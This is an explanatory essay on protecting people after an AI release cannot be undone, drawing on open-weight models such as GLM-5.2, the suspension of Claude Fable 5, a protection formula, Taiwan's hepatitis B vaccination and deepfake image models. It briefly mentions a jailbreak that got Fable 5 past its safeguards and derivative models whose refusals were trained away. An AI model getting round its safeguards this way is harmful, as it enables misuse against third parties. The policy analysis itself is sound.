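# After an irreversible AI release: protecting those not yet exposed

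## What makes an AI release irreversible, and who is not yet exposed?

An AI release is irreversible when no one can find and remove all the copies. This usually happens when a developer lets anyone download a model, but it also happens with stolen models, databases of faces scraped from the web, and research findings that help attackers as well as defenders. Takedowns, recalls and court orders remove only some of the copies. After such a release, it is still possible to protect people and things, but only those that the released item has not yet reached.

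In June 2026 one AI release ended overnight, and a few days later another became impossible to end. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of security partners. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and the worry behind it seemed to be a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable means of checking nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for every customer in the world that same day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) calls this the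 first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. (The gap was nearer three weeks than two.)

On 16 June, with Fable 5 still off, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its learned parameters. The MIT licence on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lets anyone copy, change, pass on and sell it. Z.ai advertised "no regional limits" (reproduced in FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2*). The chip maker NVIDIA offers its own packaged copy worldwide. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, counted nine companies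 selling access to the model a day after publication. By then, nobody, including Z.ai, could have switched GLM-5.2 off as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in an evening.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, describe GLM-5.2 as the market's reply on the day after the directive. That date is slightly too early. On 13 June, only subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan had access. Z.ai released the weights three days later, and until then it could still have decided not to.

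Even after the Fable shut-off, people kept whatever code or advice they had obtained from the model between 9 and 12 June. Anthropic could still review past use, because it stores Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and it could change what happened next. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The change reached every user at once because every request went through systems that applied it.

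### Weights, copies and the one-way rule

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute an output for each input, and training sets their values. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 1.51 terabytes, the download size Willison gives. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But the finished product is a file, and copying it is cheap and leaves the original in place.

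As long as the developer keeps the model's weights private, users send requests to a server and receive answers. The server's operator can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or switch the model off. All of these controls depend on requests passing through the server. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see their requests.

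People who download a model can also change it. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that reported on open weights in 2024, lists the common methods: fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory), pruning (removing some of the numbers), and merging several models into one. All of them take far less money and skill than training from scratch. People other than the developer often redistribute the modified copy, called a derivative model. A translator might build one for a neglected language. Someone else might train away the model's refusals and put that version online, where anyone can download it and have a model without safeguards, with no need to do the training themselves.

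It follows that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, co-developed the framework and so accepts this rule. One party can decide to open a model, but closing it again would require the cooperation of every holder, including holders nobody knows about.

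In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded it and put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The French company Mistral distributed its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central download for the developer to delete. The file stays available as long as one person with the complete file remains online, as 404 Media noted in its coverage of an earlier Mistral model.

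The rule describes how copying usually goes, but it has exceptions. GitHub, the code-sharing site, told the NTIA that anything posted publicly online is obscure by default, which seems right. If an unknown developer uploads a model and deletes it an hour later, before anyone downloads it, the release is over. Copies in unknown hands make a release irreversible, regardless of the licence or the developer's intention. A developer can rarely show that there are no such copies, since one site's download count leaves out every copy that people made from those downloads.

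### Four kinds of release

Once a model's weights are published, copies of the model file and its derivatives spread to hosting sites, cloud companies, businesses and private users, many of whom hold them openly. A person, system or record is exposed when the released item has reached it in a way that later action cannot undo. Holding a copy does not by itself count as exposure. A hospital is exposed if an attacker has used the model to help steal its patient files. Another hospital that runs the same vulnerable software is at risk, but its technicians can still do something about it. A company that has built a product on a flawed open-weight model is likewise at risk but not yet exposed. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot force a fix on such companies, but a company can still install one.

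Leaked weights are the same sort of file as published weights, but taken without permission. The first holder is a thief or an insider, whose aims determine what happens next. A hobbyist may post the file publicly, as happened in 2023 with LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant for approved researchers. A spy agency would presumably keep it secret. There may then be only one stolen copy, but the release is still irreversible if nobody can find it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but secret thefts could have gone undocumented. Exposure works as it does for published weights, but the model is likely to be stronger, because closed models are on average more capable.

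A database of scraped biometric data (measurements of the body that identify a person) can harm the people in it, whereas a model can also harm people who appear nowhere in it. To build a face database, a company collects photographs from public web pages, and its software computes a face template from each face, a list of numbers used for matching. The photographs, the templates and the links from each face to its source page can all spread. The scraper holds copies, and so does anyone who bought them or obtained them through a leak. Once a person's template is in a copy that no one can delete, that person is exposed, even if nobody has ever searched for them, because people cannot change their faces as they change their passwords.

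A dual-use finding is a research result that can be used for both protection and attack, such as a change that makes a virus more infectious or a weakness in a widely used cipher. Deleting the paper would not remove the knowledge from readers' notes and memories, or stop another laboratory from finding the same result independently. Exposure happens when someone applies the finding, for example when an altered virus infects a person or an eavesdropper uses the weakness to read a secret message recorded years ago.

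### Would-be users and possible victims

"People whom the release hasn't reached" can mean would-be users, who want the item but have not obtained it, or possible victims, against whom somebody might use it. One person can belong to both groups. The unexposed cohort consists only of possible victims. It covers the people, systems or records, present or future, that someone can still protect before the item reaches them.

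The two are easy to confuse because anything that keeps a dangerous model from would-be users looks like protection for everyone else, and sometimes it is. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish releasing a model from making it usable. They estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight high-end chips, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Their rule of thumb for memory is the file size plus a fifth, so GLM-5.2 at full precision would need 1.8 terabytes. That would take 23 of the same chips, or roughly $575,000 at early-2025 prices, which very few people who would like to misuse GLM-5.2 could afford.

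Users don't need to own the hardware, though, because they can pay a company to host the model. Most of the nine hosts that Willison counted charged $1.40 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). Hosting gives users less freedom than owning the hardware, since a host can watch its customers and cut them off. Lack of skill is also a weak barrier. Tse and colleagues sort users into four tiers, from ordinary people who never touch the weights to teams with a developer's resources. They warn that these tiers don't stay separate, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users.

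A more basic difficulty is that the number of victims does not rise and fall with the number of users. If a measure keeps 90% of would-be users from getting a model, but the remaining 10% are the skilled and determined ones, the number of break-ins may hardly change, because one attacker can work through thousands of targets. Protections for potential victims don't depend on who holds a copy. Bengio and colleagues list several, including multi-factor logins, offline backups, and checks by DNA suppliers on orders for dangerous sequences. But they say there is little concrete evidence of how well any of these work against AI-enabled attacks, and their examples come from older threats. The case for starting with potential victims therefore rests more on reasoning about how models are copied than on measured results.

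### Defining a cohort by date

Nobody can list every unexposed person or machine by name. A date often does the job instead.

| Dividing date | Who or what is still unexposed | Where the date misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Children born after a scraper took its last copy of the web | The scraper may come back |
| First posting of a photo | People with no public photo at the time of the scrape | A school or a friend may have posted one earlier |
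| Patching of a system | Machines whose owners installed the fix before an attacker arrived | An intruder may have got in first and stayed |
| Encryption of a message | Messages sent after the switch to a sound cipher | The same secret may also sit in an older message |

Each line compares the date in the table with the day the released item could first do its damage. The second date is often harder to establish, because scrapers give no notice and a company may learn of a break-in months later. Patching is more complicated because the unexposed cohort also includes unpatched machines that no attacker has touched. These machines are unprotected, and each stays in the cohort only until someone breaks in.

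The cohorts also change in different ways. Births add new members every day, so a ban on further scraping protects more people the longer it holds. Changing a system's cipher once protects all later messages on that system. Patching protects one machine at a time, and only if the owner installs the patch, while attackers keep compromising unpatched machines. A measure's value to each cohort depends on the future harm it can prevent, minus its cost.

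### Reversal, slowing and protection

Reversal means undoing the release by takedown, deletion, recall or court order. Slowing means making new copies harder to get or run, without affecting existing ones. Protecting the unexposed means changing something about the possible victims, or about what can reach them, so that a copy does less damage no matter who has it.

Deleting a released model can reverse the release or only slow its spread, depending on when it happens. If Microsoft had deleted WizardLM 2 before anyone downloaded it, the deletion would have reversed the release. A few hours later, once people had copies, deleting it could only slow the spread by deterring casual users. Slowing the spread is most useful when somebody uses the extra time. A month's delay in the spread of a hacking tool helps owners who patch their machines during that month, but mostly just postpones the break-in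 for everyone else.

Even a complete reversal can protect few people. When Anthropic examined the report behind the June directive, it found that every other model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the shut-off took a widely used product from all its customers and left that particular attack available elsewhere.

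Developers of open-weight models have fewer options once the weights are published. Tse and colleagues advise developers to suspend a release if the model crosses one of their "red lines" for unacceptable danger. If a developer discovers this only after publication, it can no longer suspend the release, so Tse and colleagues look instead to the platforms that distribute the model and the companies that run it.

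## How can the protection still available be measured?

To estimate a measure's remaining protective value (the harm it can still prevent, less its cost), start with N, the number of people, systems or records that the released item will reach from now on if nobody acts. Multiply by h, the average harm from one exposure, to get the harm still to come. Multiply that by e, the fraction of these exposures that the measure blocks. Some of the blocked harm will happen anyway by another route, so multiply by 1 − s, where s is the share lost to substitution. Then subtract the cost, C:

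V = N × h × e × (1 − s) − C

Suppose a company's scraped face database covers 60 of a town's 100 residents, and ten more people move to the town each year for ten years. If nobody acts, the company will eventually add everyone, so N is 140 (the 40 residents it hasn't reached and the 100 newcomers). A ban on scraping that is 50% effective keeps 70 of them out of the database. A rival company collects 40% of those 70 anyway, so the ban protects 42 people, or 30% of 140. If nobody new moved in, N would be 40 and the ban would protect only 12.

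The calculation excludes the 60 residents already in the database. Their exposure is bad for them, but it doesn't affect whether the ban is worth having. That depends heavily on the number of newcomers. If each entry does $1,000 of harm and enforcement costs $20,000, the ban produces a net gain of $22,000 in the growing town and a net loss of $8,000 in the static one.

### Discounting and delay

The sum so far ignores time. Suppose the company adds the first 40 residents at ten a year over four years, and each newcomer in the year they arrive. Economists usually count a later benefit for less than an immediate one, by a discount rate r. The formula then becomes a sum over the years t in which the measure operates, with C as the present value of its cost:

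V = Σ [Nₜ × h × e × (1 − s) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ] − C

Discounted at 3% a year, the 42 protected people count as about 37. Delaying a ban reduces protection more than discounting does, because each of the first four years without a ban adds 20 people to the database and each later year adds ten.

| Years before the ban starts | Entries still to come | Protected, no substitution | Protected, 40% substitution | Protected, 90% substitution |
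|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 70 | 42 | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| 8 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If enforcement costs $20,000 and discounting is ignored, the ban stops being worthwhile well before the number of people it protects falls to zero. At 40% substitution, the limit is a delay of about three years and eight months. If the ban starts at once, the limit is about 71% substitution. A more effective ban doesn't help much if substitution is high. With 90% substitution, a perfect ban protects 14 people, fewer than a half-effective ban with 40% substitution that starts four years late.

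### What changes the numbers

New entrants keep N up, and saturation (the item having reached nearly everyone it can) brings it down. It matters whether the saturated group is users or victims. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) discusses open image models that people use to make fake sexual images of real women and men. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so keeping them from would-be users is generally no longer feasible. But most people do not yet appear in any such image. Kapoor and colleagues think platforms can still crack down on models built specifically for this purpose, and on the images themselves.

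Obsolescence lowers the harm from an item whether or not anyone acts. People abandon a language model when a better one appears, and a filter that recognises only the old model's output loses its value at the same time. The harm may continue through the newer model, though, in which case the filter loses its value only because one source of harm has replaced another. Stolen secrets also go out of date, though records of people's faces do so much more slowly. Mosca's inequality, a rule of thumb in cryptography, compares how long a secret must be kept with how long its protection will last.

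Substitution is the hardest quantity to estimate, and it can change quickly. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so blocking access to a closed model's abilities may help for only months before an open model offers the same ones. But substitution is also easy to overestimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions under which a company could drop its safeguards against misuse without adding to the total risk, because an equally capable rival model has weaker ones. Malicious users would have to know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Closing off a route to harm would achieve nothing only if similar conditions held,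 so assuming 100% substitution is usually too pessimistic.

How much protection is lost to substitution also depends on the harm. Few people who get dangerous health advice from a chatbot were looking for it, so if one company fixes its chatbot, most of its users won't seek out a worse one. Someone who intends harm is more likely to look for an alternative. Measures that make potential victims less vulnerable, such as patching software flaws, tend to lose less to substitution than measures against one model, though an attacker can still look for another flaw.

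### When one user is enough

Counting exposures works when harm is roughly proportional to their number. It is misleading when a single success does most of the damage, as with an engineered virus that starts a pandemic. Suppose 1,000 people would use a released model to try to make such a virus, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically 100%. A safeguard that stops 900 of them lowers the chance to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so stopping 90% of users cuts the chance of disaster by only a little over a third.

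If each person's chance is one in 10,000, the same measure cuts the overall chance from 9.5% to 1.0%, a reduction of nearly 90%. So a count of users is a fair guide to the fall in risk only when each person is very unlikely to succeed. Both figures also assume that the measure stops people at random, not the least skilled first. A better calculation for harms of this kind multiplies the fall in the event's probability by the harm the event would do, then subtracts the cost of the measure. It accounts for measures that make the event smaller, such as a stock of vaccines, through the size of the harm.

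### Waiting, before and after the release

Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently showed why it can be better to delay an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher's example was whether to develop a piece of wild land. Land preserved this year can still be developed next year, after the planner has learned more about its value, but development can't be undone. Losing the chance to use later information is a disadvantage of developing now, even for a planner who isn't averse to risk. Henry found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

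The same argument applies to models. Suppose a model would bring $10 million of benefits in each of two years, after which it is obsolete. There is a 20% chance that it's dangerous, in which case it brings $60 million of harm in the second year instead of the benefit. A year of testing would show whether it is dangerous. Releasing the weights now is worth 10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60), or $6 million, while never releasing them is worth nothing. But waiting a year and releasing the model only if it's safe is worth 0.8 × 10, or $8 million. If the developer could recall the model, releasing it immediately would be best, with $10 million of benefits in the first year, an expected $8 million in the second, and no harm. In this example, waiting is better only because the developer can't recall the model.

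After the release, the argument still applies to later choices, including whether to publish the next model, and to protective measures that are hard to undo. A hospital that spends its security budget on replacing one system can't spend the same money on another, so it may be better to find out first which system attackers are likely to target.

After a release, though, waiting does harm that it didn't do before, because exposures continue in the meantime and they are irreversible too. The reasoning that favours caution before a release therefore often favours quick, reversible action after it. In the town with the face database, spending a year studying how best to design the ban leaves six fewer people protected if the study takes place in the first four years. The study is worthwhile only if the improvement to the ban outweighs that loss. A temporary measure that's easy to drop, such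 as a pause in scraping while the study runs, avoids most of the dilemma.

### Marginal risk

To estimate substitution, one has to know what people could do without the released item. Developers face much the same problem before a release, when they try to estimate its marginal risk: the risk it adds to what people could already do with other available means. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps:

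1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily new or better defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven published analyses of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but they don't show an added risk on their own. Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two threats themselves. They found a considerable added risk for fake sexual images, because open models let people with no skill make pictures of a particular person. They found a low one for automated searches for software flaws. In February 2024, they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully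 used open models for this. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could find previously unknown flaws and that state-linked groups were using AI in cyber operations. Someone repeating the exercise today might well reach a different answer on software flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete method for deciding on releases. It doesn't compare risks with benefits or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

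Measuring marginal risk before a release, or substitution after it, involves comparing the model with the alternatives. If a model only repeats biology anyone can read on Wikipedia, publishing it adds little risk and deleting it later would prevent little harm.

### How small additions pile up

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose developers accept any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk from the models already available. After ten such releases the total risk could be 63% higher, and after thirty more than four times as high, without any release breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before.

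A fixed baseline avoids this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already released. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use. Another option is to limit total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

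A moving baseline appeals to developers because absolute risks are difficult to measure when the worst outcomes are rare, and because strict safeguards cost money. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's.

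This reasoning can be sound for one company considered alone. Williams and colleagues use a comparison to asbestos to show how it can go wrong. A worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other mines. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

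The appropriate baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to take down one model should compare it with today's alternatives, since its users would turn to those. A developer deciding whether to add another model needs a fixed baseline or a limit on the total. Governments considering several takedowns should assess them together, because removing one of ten interchangeable models may prevent almost nothing, while removing all ten, where possible, could prevent a great deal.

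### Hepatitis B in Taiwan

Public health has good long-term data on protecting people who have not yet been exposed, but there is no comparable record for AI releases. Before 1984, around 15–20% of adults in Taiwan carried the hepatitis B virus, which can cause liver cancer decades after infection. Many had caught it from their mothers at birth. Although doctors could not remove the virus from carriers, they could prevent most of the next generation from catching it.

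In July 1984 Taiwan began the world's first national programme to vaccinate newborns against the virus. For two years it covered only the babies of infected mothers, and from July 1986 it covered all newborns. Older children could get catch-up doses in the following years. Hu, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Seroprevalence of hepatitis B virus in Taiwan*, used blood tests from 17,611 students who entered a medical university between 2005 and 2016:

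| Date of birth | Students | Chronically infected | Newborns in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1974 | 1,250 | 9.7% | None |
| July 1974 – June 1979 | 958 | 10.2% | None |
| July 1979 – June 1984 | 1,633 | 6.6% | None |
| July 1984 – June 1986 | 969 | 4.2% | Babies of infected mothers |
| July 1986 – June 1988 | 2,132 | 1.8% | All |
| July 1988 – June 1990 | 2,366 | 1.1% | All |
| July 1990 – June 1992 | 2,317 | 1.3% | All |
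| July 1992 – June 1994 | 2,267 | 0.7% | All |
| July 1994 – June 1996 | 1,980 | 0.3% | All |
| July 1996 – June 1999 | 1,739 | 0.6% | All |

Medical students aren't typical of the population, but Taiwan CDC, the national disease control agency, gave a similar figure for children under six in 2016: less than 0.8% carried the virus. The fall began among people born before the programme. Some of them had received catch-up doses, and Taiwan had also started screening donated blood in 1974 and promoting disposable needles in 1980.

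Liver cancer fell as well. *Long-term Effects of Hepatitis B Immunization of Infants in Preventing Liver Cancer* (Chang, You and colleagues, 2016) studied 1,509 liver cancer patients aged 6 to 26. Each year there were 0.92 cases per 100,000 people born before the programme and 0.23 per 100,000 born after it, a fall of 75%. This slightly overstates the effect, because the later group was younger on average and liver cancer becomes more common with age. Within age groups, the risk was 74% lower at ages 6–9, 66% at 10–14, 63% at 15–19 and 58% at 20–26.

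*Association of Nationwide Hepatitis B Vaccination and Antiviral Therapy Programs* (Chiang, Jhuang and colleagues, 2022) followed the trend up to age 39 and separated the effect of birth year from the effects of age and calendar year. It estimated that liver cancer was 80% less common among people born in 2007–11 than among those born in 1982–86, though the youngest group had so few cases that the true fall could be anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%. It also estimated an 82% fall in deaths from other chronic liver disease, but that estimate is so uncertain that there may have been no fall.

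Birth cohorts differ in more ways than vaccination, so these comparisons can't prove that the vaccine caused the whole decline. A trial in Qidong, China, suggests that the vaccine caused most of it. Researchers there assigned about 41,000 newborns to vaccination and a similar number to a control group. According to the review *Hepatitis B Vaccine*, the vaccine was 72% effective against liver cancer after 37 years.

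Vaccination did little for people who already had the virus. *Elimination of Hepatitis B in Highly Endemic Settings* (Liu and Chen, 2020) reports that 12–15% of adults over 35 were still carriers. In 2003, Taiwan began paying for antiviral drugs, which control the virus but don't cure it. Chiang and colleagues found that liver cancer fell by 53% between 1999–2003 and 2014–18, separately from the birth-year effect, and they link the fall to the drugs.

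The programme did well on nearly every term of the formula. Births kept adding to N, and coverage rose from 89% of babies born in 1984 to 98% of those born in 2019. An early evaluation, 18 months after the start, found that 85% of babies born to infected mothers had escaped chronic infection. Substitution was close to zero, because an immune child is protected whether the virus comes from a mother or a needle. Discounting would have been the main weakness, because liver cancer usually takes four or five decades to develop. At 3% a year, a case prevented 40 years from now counts for less than a third of one prevented today.

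### Where the comparison with digital copies fails

Vaccination also slows the spread of the virus, since a protected baby won't grow up to infect her own children. Protecting a hospital from a released model doesn't reduce the number of copies or stop anyone from making more. The only benefit to society is the hospital's own protection, except where attackers use one victim to reach the next.

Attackers study defences and look for ways round them, which a virus doesn't do. They can also move to an unprotected target, so substitution will nearly always be higher than it was in Taiwan. Derivative models add to the problem because people keep improving what was released. Taiwan's vaccine changed once, in 1992, when a version made in yeast replaced the one made from blood plasma, but the virus remained much the same.

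Taiwan also had a household register for identifying whom to protect, whereas no such register exists for vulnerable machines. Vaccinators could give the first dose at birth, before most exposures had happened.

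## What can still be done once model weights are public?

No one keeps a register of a published model's copies, but most people who use such a model get it through a site that hosts the file, a cloud firm that runs it, or an app store that offers a simple program for using it. Any of these companies could refuse them. After publication, protection depends mainly on these companies and on whoever can put pressure on them.

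The developer can no longer monitor use, update every copy, ban users or withdraw the model, and it is too late to filter the training data or release the model in stages. It can still enforce the licence, which matters to people who fear a lawsuit. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 under a licence with two conditions. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months, and a product with over 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. Neither condition concerns misuse, and one that did presumably wouldn't deter someone who wants to attack a hospital.

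### Who can still refuse

| Who acts | What they can do | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Delete a model, close the uploader's account | People who look only on well-known sites | Anyone who has a copy or finds a re-upload |
| Cloud providers | Refuse to run a model or a website that relies on it | People without strong hardware | Owners of suitable computers, customers of a laxer provider |
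| App stores | Remove an app | Phone users with no technical skill | People who open the same service in a browser |
| Payment firms | Refuse to handle a site's payments | Businesses that live on subscriptions | Hobbyists who share for free, sellers who take cryptocurrency |
| Employers | Keep a model off work systems | Staff at work | Staff at home, and all outsiders |
| Public purchasers | Refuse products that contain a model | Agencies and their contractors | Anyone who sells nothing to the government |
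| Courts | Order a defendant to stop or pay damages | People and companies they can identify and reach | Anonymous users, most people abroad |

None of these measures stops someone who already has the file and a machine that can run it, which is the standard objection to them. Defenders reply that friction stops casual users, who will give up if a model takes an evening to set up. How much this helps depends on the harm. Friction does little against an engineered virus, where one skilled user is enough. It should do more against fake sexual images, where the users are numerous and mostly unskilled. Researchers have counted the models used to make such images.

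### Counting the image models

A general image model can draw people, but it usually can't draw a private individual whose face wasn't in its training data. A user can add the face by fine-tuning, which takes little computing power with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 3,000 by 3,000 numbers, nine million in all. LoRA keeps these numbers fixed and trains two smaller tables, one of 3,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 3,000, then adds their product to the layer. The two tables hold 96,000 numbers, about 1% of the original. The result is a small file that people can easily copy and share.

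*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how many derivative models of this kind people were sharing publicly. According to the makers' notes and tutorials the study found, making one can take as little as 20 photographs of the person, 15 minutes, and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer can have.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, hosted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of the hundred most popular, 97 depicted women, mainly actors and musicians. The tag is sometimes misleading, as one of the "celebrities" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

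Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 derivatives of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. The derivatives came from Civitai and Hugging Face, and the sample left out models that hardly anyone used.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Models of an identifiable person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Share of those depicting women | 95% | 97% |
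| Models with a sexual purpose in the name | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |

Flux came out in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons in the Civitai sample were of real people.

The study sorted models by their apparent purpose and didn't test which ones had lost a safeguard. The bottom row of the table is the closest estimate of the share of models altered for forbidden uses, and it is probably too low. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them if the example pictures on the model's page were innocent, so uploaders had a reason to choose innocent names. On Hugging Face, models that advertised sexual content made up about 4% of the models in the sample but 9% of the Stable Diffusion downloads and 13% of the Flux downloads.

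The download figure can overstate or understate misuse. One person can download the same model twice, or use it to make a harmless picture. But one downloaded model can produce any number of images, and the count leaves out models that people share in private groups.

A fairly small group made most of the celebrity models. Half of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded celebrity models had uploaded only one each. The other half uploaded 96% of the total, including 975 models from a single account. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such users, which would at least take away their audience. Cutting off their income would do much less, because they earned very little. Tips for all the celebrity models came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents a model.

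### What Civitai removed and what came back

Civitai itself needed money, and payment firms had more effect on it than its critics had managed alone. Under pressure from these firms, the site first stopped paying for content with real people's likenesses and made it harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). It still lost its card processor, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer pay by card for the currency they spend on making images (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That same month, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing the payment firms and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would hamper the trade "at least temporarily".

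Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save the models, and they now worked faster. By July, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Hugging Face already had a rule against content that shows people without their explicit consent, but it seems to have relied on users to report violations.

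The objection about existing copies was partly right. Five thousand is about a seventh of the celebrity models on Civitai at the end of 2024, and the site probably had more by May, so most of the models didn't reappear on the most obvious alternative site. But the archivists may have saved the popular ones first, in which case more than a seventh of the use survived, and the figure excludes copies on smaller sites or private disks.

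The ban on new uploads probably mattered more than the deletions. Deleting the original did little for a woman whose model had already been downloaded thousands of times. But Civitai had received almost 2,400 new celebrity models in December 2024. At that rate, a year's uploads would nearly equal the existing stock, and some would depict people who had no model in circulation before. A determined enemy can still make a model in 15 minutes, but the ban takes away the ready-made version that strangers could otherwise find by typing in a name.

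Civitai's rule on children suggests that checking models before they are published helps. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic pictures of minors. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child sexual abuse images, and it was removing another five to ten models a month. The blocked uploaders presumably kept their files, but they couldn't share them with the site's millions of visitors, and there was no public collection for anyone to archive.

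### Apps that need one photograph

Models trained to depict a particular person matter less than they used to, because newer tools can work from a single picture. A "nudifier" is a website or app that turns an uploaded photograph of someone into a fake nude within minutes. Its customers never handle weights and may not know which model they are using. They depend on the company that runs the service, which depends on other companies.

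*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps these dependencies from more than a hundred sources. In one, the news outlet Indicator audited 85 nudifier websites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. In another, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. The apps had been downloaded 705 million times in total, presumably often for ordinary photo editing, and had earned $117 million. Both companies removed dozens of the apps, but only after journalists asked about them.

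The case for friction is fairly good here. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A teenager who would use an app on a classmate's photo may well be unwilling to spend a weekend learning to run an image model. Because there are many such teenagers, each with a few potential victims, stopping most of them should prevent a good part of the harm.

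Still, some users move to another site when theirs is shut down. In February 2018 Reddit banned a forum of over 90,000 subscribers who swapped celebrities' faces into pornography, and many of them went to a site called MrDeepFakes. By May 2025 that site had more than 650,000 users. It then closed permanently after an unnamed service provider cut it off and it lost its data. Its members lost the forum and its archive but kept the software on their own computers. Ding and colleagues want researchers to study the ripple effects of such interventions. For now, the claim that friction reduces the number of images rests more on common sense about teenagers than on measurement.

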